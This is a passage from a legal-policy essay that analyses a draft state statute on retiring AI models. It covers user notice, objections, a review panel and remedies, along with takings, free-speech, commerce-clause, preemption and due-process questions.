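A law that applied only when a model was withdrawn everywhere would produce fewer disputes, but it would not have covered GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, because the model remained on OpenAI's API. The second half of the clause stops a developer from avoiding the Act by putting a new model behind an old name. That half needs a definition of "substantially", since developers update models often. The FRONTIER Act leaves a similar definition to an agency, which can revise it more easily than a legislature.

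### Notice and objections

> **3. Notice.** At least 90 days before retirement, the developer must write to every account that used the model in the last six months. The notice must give the date, the developer's reasons, the replacement, a way to copy conversation records, the plans for the weights and instructions for objecting. A developer that withdraws a model to prevent serious harm, or because a government orders it to, must instead send the notice within seven days of the withdrawal.

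*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) found that developers' own policies promise anything from no notice to six months. In both cases where the study could compare promised notice with actual notice, the developer gave less than it had promised. Mistral gave three months' notice for one model instead of six. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced it would shut down a version of GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. A statute would therefore add enforcement even if its notice period were no longer than the one companies already promise. Six months would help businesses that must test a replacement, but the developer would have to run the old model for longer. Sixty days, Anthropic's minimum, would leave little time to review objections.

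The duty to let users copy their records responds to what happened in China in July 2026. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ByteDance's Doubao announced a period after the shutdown in which users could still view and save their histories, while the notices from Alibaba's Qwen offered no such period. The paper also examines 89 posts and more than 3,000 comments and replies on the social network RedNote. Users found that saved conversations did not necessarily restore a companion's shared memories or familiar manner, so copying is useful but cannot replace access.

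> **4. Objections.** Within 30 days of the notice, an account holder in this state may object by describing a harm that the replacement would not prevent. A state preservation officer may object to the deletion of weights.

A legislature could let anyone object, which would be simple and democratic but attract thousands of identical letters. It could instead rely on user associations, which can afford experts but may know little about individual members' circumstances. The draft calls for individual facts because hearings are good at establishing them. The preservation officer could raise a model's possible interests without a court having to decide whether a model can be a party.

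### The record, the panel and the standard

> **5. Record.** The developer must give the panel its figures on cost and use, its comparison of the model with the replacement, and any safety findings it relies on. Objectors may see this material, except trade secrets, which the panel must summarise for them. The panel decides on written evidence unless a case depends on whether somebody is telling the truth.

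Oral hearings with cross-examination in every case would cost far more, and *Mathews v. Eldridge* suggests they add little when the evidence is mostly documents. A comment period without individual decisions would be cheaper but a poor way to decide what one person needs.

> **6. Panel.** Three salaried state officials decide objections. None may have worked for an AI developer or held a financial interest in one during the previous three years. A flat annual fee on covered developers pays for the panel.

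A company's own committee would be cheaper and would understand the technology, but the company would save money whenever its committee rejected an objection. An arbitrator acceptable to both sides, one of the options in the 1986 Act on doctors, would be more independent. But a company that repeatedly appears before the same arbitrators knows much more about them than a customer who appears once. Courts are also independent, but a judge may take longer than 90 days to reach a case.

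> **7. Decision.** The developer need not justify the retirement. The panel must extend an objector's access if she shows that losing the model would probably cause her substantial harm that the replacement would not prevent. The developer can defeat an extension by showing that it would create a serious safety risk or cost more than $5,000 per successful objector.

A stronger law would allow retirement only for good cause, the standard Tennessee law set for utilities stopping service. Users would then have a claim to the model itself, and the panel would have to second-guess how a company divides scarce servers among its products. A weaker law would require only a rational reason, and cost would nearly always qualify. The draft leaves the decision to retire a model to the developer and limits disputes to people who need more time.

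Each side has to prove what it is better placed to know. An objector can describe her own situation, perhaps with a letter from a clinician, and the developer has the cost and safety data. If the evidence on harm is evenly balanced, the objector loses.

### Access during the review, remedies and appeal

> **8. Access during the review.** If the panel has not decided by the retirement date, objectors keep access for up to 45 more days. This does not apply to an emergency withdrawal under clause 3.

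American nursing-home residents usually keep their beds until an appeal ends. The same rule would be expensive for AI retirements, because a developer would have to keep servers running for a few people, with no fixed end date. Under the European rules for platforms, a restriction stays in force during a complaint, which costs the company nothing but makes a successful complaint less useful.

> **9. Remedies.** An extension lasts up to 180 days at the old price. If the cost limit prevents an extension, the developer must pay each successful objector $500 towards moving to another service. The developer must keep the weights and software that can run them for ten years, unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence that keeping them is dangerous.

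The burden of proof is heavier for deletion because deletion is irreversible. The main alternatives are to publish the weights, as the Stop Killing Games campaign would do with game software, or to deposit them with a steward or in escrow. Unlike the draft, either would protect users if the developer went bankrupt. But publication would remove the developer's safeguards, and an escrow would create another place from which someone could steal the model.

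> **10. Appeal and enforcement.** Either side may appeal to a state court within 30 days, on the panel's record. Only the attorney general may seek penalties, and only in court. This Act does not remove any claim under a contract or another law.

The last sentence makes the Act a mandate and not a safe harbour, so users keep their contract claims.

### One retirement under the draft

Suppose a developer announces that it will retire a model, and 2,000 people in the state object. These figures and those that follow are invented. Staff screen each objection in 15 minutes, which takes 500 hours, and find that 300 objections describe a harm particular to the person. They spend four hours reviewing each of those, or 1,200 hours. At $90 an hour, the screening and review cost $153,000, and ten reviewers finish in a little over four weeks, about a month before the retirement date.

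The panel accepts 120 objections. The smallest group of servers that can run the model costs $50,000 a month, and the engineers who maintain it cost another $20,000 a month. Six months of service costs $420,000, or $3,500 for each successful objector, so the cost limit does not apply and the panel orders the extension. If losing the model abruptly would cause each objector $5,000 of harm, the extension prevents $600,000 of harm. The review and the service together cost $573,000.

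That margin is thin, since the 300 full reviews would use it up if the developer spent one hour of staff time answering each. The calculation also assumes that people can adapt within six months. If they can't, the extension would only postpone the harm.

A large number of objections could also overwhelm the panel. If an organised campaign produced 20,000, about as many as the signatures on the petitions for GPT-4o, screening alone would take 5,000 hours, and the same ten reviewers would need more than 15 weeks in total. The panel would miss the retirement date and perhaps run past the 45 extra days as well. Staff would have to group identical objections and decide them together.

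If only 30 objectors succeeded, the same servers would cost $14,000 for each of them. The developer would owe them $15,000 in total and could switch the model off on time. Under the cost limit, the developer has to keep the model running only if at least 84 objectors succeed, so whether a disabled user keeps her model depends partly on how many others also need it. A legislature could avoid this by paying every successful objector a fixed sum, but some of them need the model more than the money.

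If the model instead stays on the developer's API, the servers are already running, so 120 extensions might cost $15 a month each, or $10,800 in all.

A law that required only preservation of the weights would cost even less. Storing three copies of a two-terabyte model at $25 per terabyte a month would cost $18,000 over ten years. Yearly tests that the model still runs might add $5,000 a year, and 20 hours of checking by officials would add $1,800.

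| | Draft, model leaves every product | Draft, model stays on API | Weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of objections | $153,000 | $153,000 | None |
| Six months' service for 120 people | $420,000 | $10,800 | None |
| Weights for ten years | $69,800 | $69,800 | $69,800 |
| Total | $642,800 | $233,600 | $69,800 |
| Harm to current users prevented | $600,000 | $600,000 | None |

These figures leave out the cost of guarding the weights, which could be much larger than the cost of storing them. The weights-only version doesn't help the 120 people, but it keeps the model available to researchers, allows for a later change of mind and preserves the model in case it has interests of its own.

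### Takings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the Fourteenth applies this rule to the states. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a California regulation that let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. Six justices held that the state had taken the growers' right to exclude people and owed compensation, even though the visits were brief.

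A developer could argue that an extension likewise hands part of its servers to other people. *Yee v. City of Escondido* (1992) gives the state a good answer. Owners of mobile-home parks argued that the city's rent control, together with state limits on evictions, forced them to accept occupants they did not want. The Court found no physical taking, because the owners had invited the tenants in. It warned that a law barring an owner from ever ending a tenancy would be a different case. The draft protects only existing customers, for a limited time.

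A court would then apply the more flexible test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) and consider the economic effect on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. The $420,000 in the example is less than 0.1 percent of the smallest covered developer's revenue. Because clause 1 covers only models released after the Act takes effect, developers would know about the duty before releasing a covered model.

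Requiring a developer to keep its own copy of a retired model's weights would take little from it. Requiring it to deliver a copy to the state or an escrow would more closely resemble the requirement in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the Court held that the government owed compensation for making raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The Court had also held, in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), that trade secrets are property. An escrow would protect users better if the developer went bankrupt, but it would be harder to defend in court.

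### Free speech

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of the laws' applications. But Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to include in a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve its own idea of balance.

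A developer might argue that its choice of which model to offer is similar, particularly if it withdrew a model because of what the model wrote. Whether a model's output counts as the developer's speech is unsettled. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, to hold that chatbot output is speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. On that view, the duty to preserve weights raises little First Amendment difficulty.

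The state would defend the extensions as a rule about continuity of service that applies whatever a model writes. That defence is incomplete, because an objector who cannot cope with the replacement's manner is asking the state to require a particular kind of text, even though the requirement is meant to protect her health. The panel should therefore judge the harm to the objector, never the merit of the model's opinions or personality. The safety exception should also stay broad enough that developers need not keep producing text they reasonably consider harmful.

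The notice requirement is easier to defend. States may require businesses to disclose plain facts about their own services if this does not unduly burden speech. The draft requires one notice for each retirement, while the Florida and Texas laws required an explanation each time a platform removed a post. A developer's reasons could be controversial, so the developer should be free to state them in its own words.

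### Effects on other states

Even without a federal statute, the Commerce Clause prevents states from discriminating against interstate trade. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), producers challenged a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, wherever the farm was. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost of compliance. The Court held that this did not by itself invalidate the law, because California treated its own farmers the same way.

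The draft also applies equally to in-state and out-of-state developers. It covers only residents' accounts, so it does not regulate sales to customers in other states. But most justices in *Ross* left room for a claim that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefit. A developer could base such a claim on the minimum size of a deployment, since the $420,000 buys service for 120 people in one state. A company facing different deadlines in many states might also have to follow the longest one everywhere.

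A company could also leave the state. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, warned in December 2026 that conflicting state rules could lead some smaller services to withdraw from difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The revenue threshold reduces that risk, but a developer could still decide not to offer its least popular models in the state.

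### Federal efforts to displace state AI laws

Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The executive branch has tried other means of limiting state AI laws. In December 2025 the President signed an order that created a task force to sue over these laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly displaces conflicting state rules, citing Colorado's AI Act as an example. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's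 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on challenges to it. Informal pressure can also work. The White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's AI bill, which then died in the Senate.

The bills in Congress would affect the draft statute differently. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that a June 2026 discussion draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. A court would have had to decide whether retirement is part of development. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower. Its Section 9 would bar new state duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Protecting users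 who lose a service falls outside all three. Clause 5 of the draft statute comes closest because it requires a developer to produce safety findings, but only those it chooses to rely on.

In November Representative Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, proposed to let more protective state laws survive. That might not save the draft in a dispute about safety, since a duty to keep an old model running protects those who depend on it but could also keep a riskier model in use. The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

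If Commerce suspended a model under a federal law of this kind, a state could not order the developer to keep serving it. The emergency exceptions in clauses 3 and 8 avoid that conflict, but the panel would also have to suspend any extensions it had already granted.

### The developer's rights before the panel

The panel is part of the state, so the Due Process Clause protects the developer in the panel's proceedings. An extension costs the developer money and ties up its equipment, so the developer must see each objection and have a chance to answer it before the panel rules. That includes medical evidence, since the developer cannot respond to a clinician's letter it has not read. The panel could protect objectors by removing their names or showing the letters only to the developer's lawyers.

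A written procedure would probably satisfy *Mathews*, because the sums are modest for a large company and much of the evidence is numerical. The developer is most vulnerable after an order, when it must pay for servers while it appeals. A court should be able to suspend the order, and if the developer wins, the state could reimburse it from the fund that supports the panel. The flat fee also matters because a panel that earned money from each extension it granted would resemble the mayor in *Tumey v. Ohio*, who received a fee only when he convicted.

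Clause 10 leaves penalties to the courts so that Congress could copy the text. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the federal securities regulator could not impose civil penalties for fraud in its own tribunal, because the Seventh Amendment, which does not bind the states, entitled the defendant to a jury.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act shows how a legislature can give developers rights when it creates an emergency power. The Commerce Secretary would have to state the basis for an order, a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the developer could demand a prompt hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. Commerce offered Anthropic nothing comparable when it forced the suspension of Claude Fable 5. Mark and Scher advise that legislators who require approval for new models should define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement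 begins. This is easier for retirements because the developer already owns the model and clause 7 confirms that the developer may withdraw it.

Objectors also gain constitutional rights. Because clause 7 uses the word "must", a user who proves her case is entitled to an extension, and the panel must decide her claim through a fair process. If the clause used "may", her position would be closer to that of the prisoner whom officials could transfer for any reason. A law that gave users only a chance to comment would not create a protected interest either, because the Supreme Court held in *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* that an entitlement to procedure alone is not property.

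### Immunity for a company's own committee

Developers would probably prefer the Texas design, in which a company's committee reviews objections and the company is immune from lawsuits if it follows the required steps. A developer with such a committee would probably remain a private actor, because the reasoning that made the Texas hospital a state actor does not readily apply to developers. Users could then lose their contract claims because of the committee's decision and have no constitutional right to a fair decision.

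The risk of state action grows if the statute gives officials a larger part in ending users' claims. In *Tulsa Professional Collection Services v. Pope* (1988), Oklahoma law cut off a dead person's unpaid creditors two months after the executor published a notice, but only if a probate court had first opened the case. The Supreme Court held that the court's involvement made the cut-off state action, so the executor had to send notice to creditors he could reasonably identify. A time limit that ran without the court's involvement would not have been state action. In *Sullivan*, a state office's check that forms were complete was not enough. A law that ended users' claims when an official approved the committee's ruling would be closer to *Pope*.

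Detailed standards for the committee would also add to the risk, as *Blum* suggests, but without any standard, as in Texas before 2023, the review would mean less.

An independent public panel removes the uncertainty. Its rulings would clearly be state action, so objectors and developers would both have due process rights against it. The retirement itself would remain private, because the developer chooses the model and the date, and the panel compels nothing by declining to grant an extension. That would change if the panel could order a model withdrawn. A legislature that still wanted to offer immunity could limit it to objections the panel had decided, so that users would give up a claim only after a hearing that the Constitution required to be fair.
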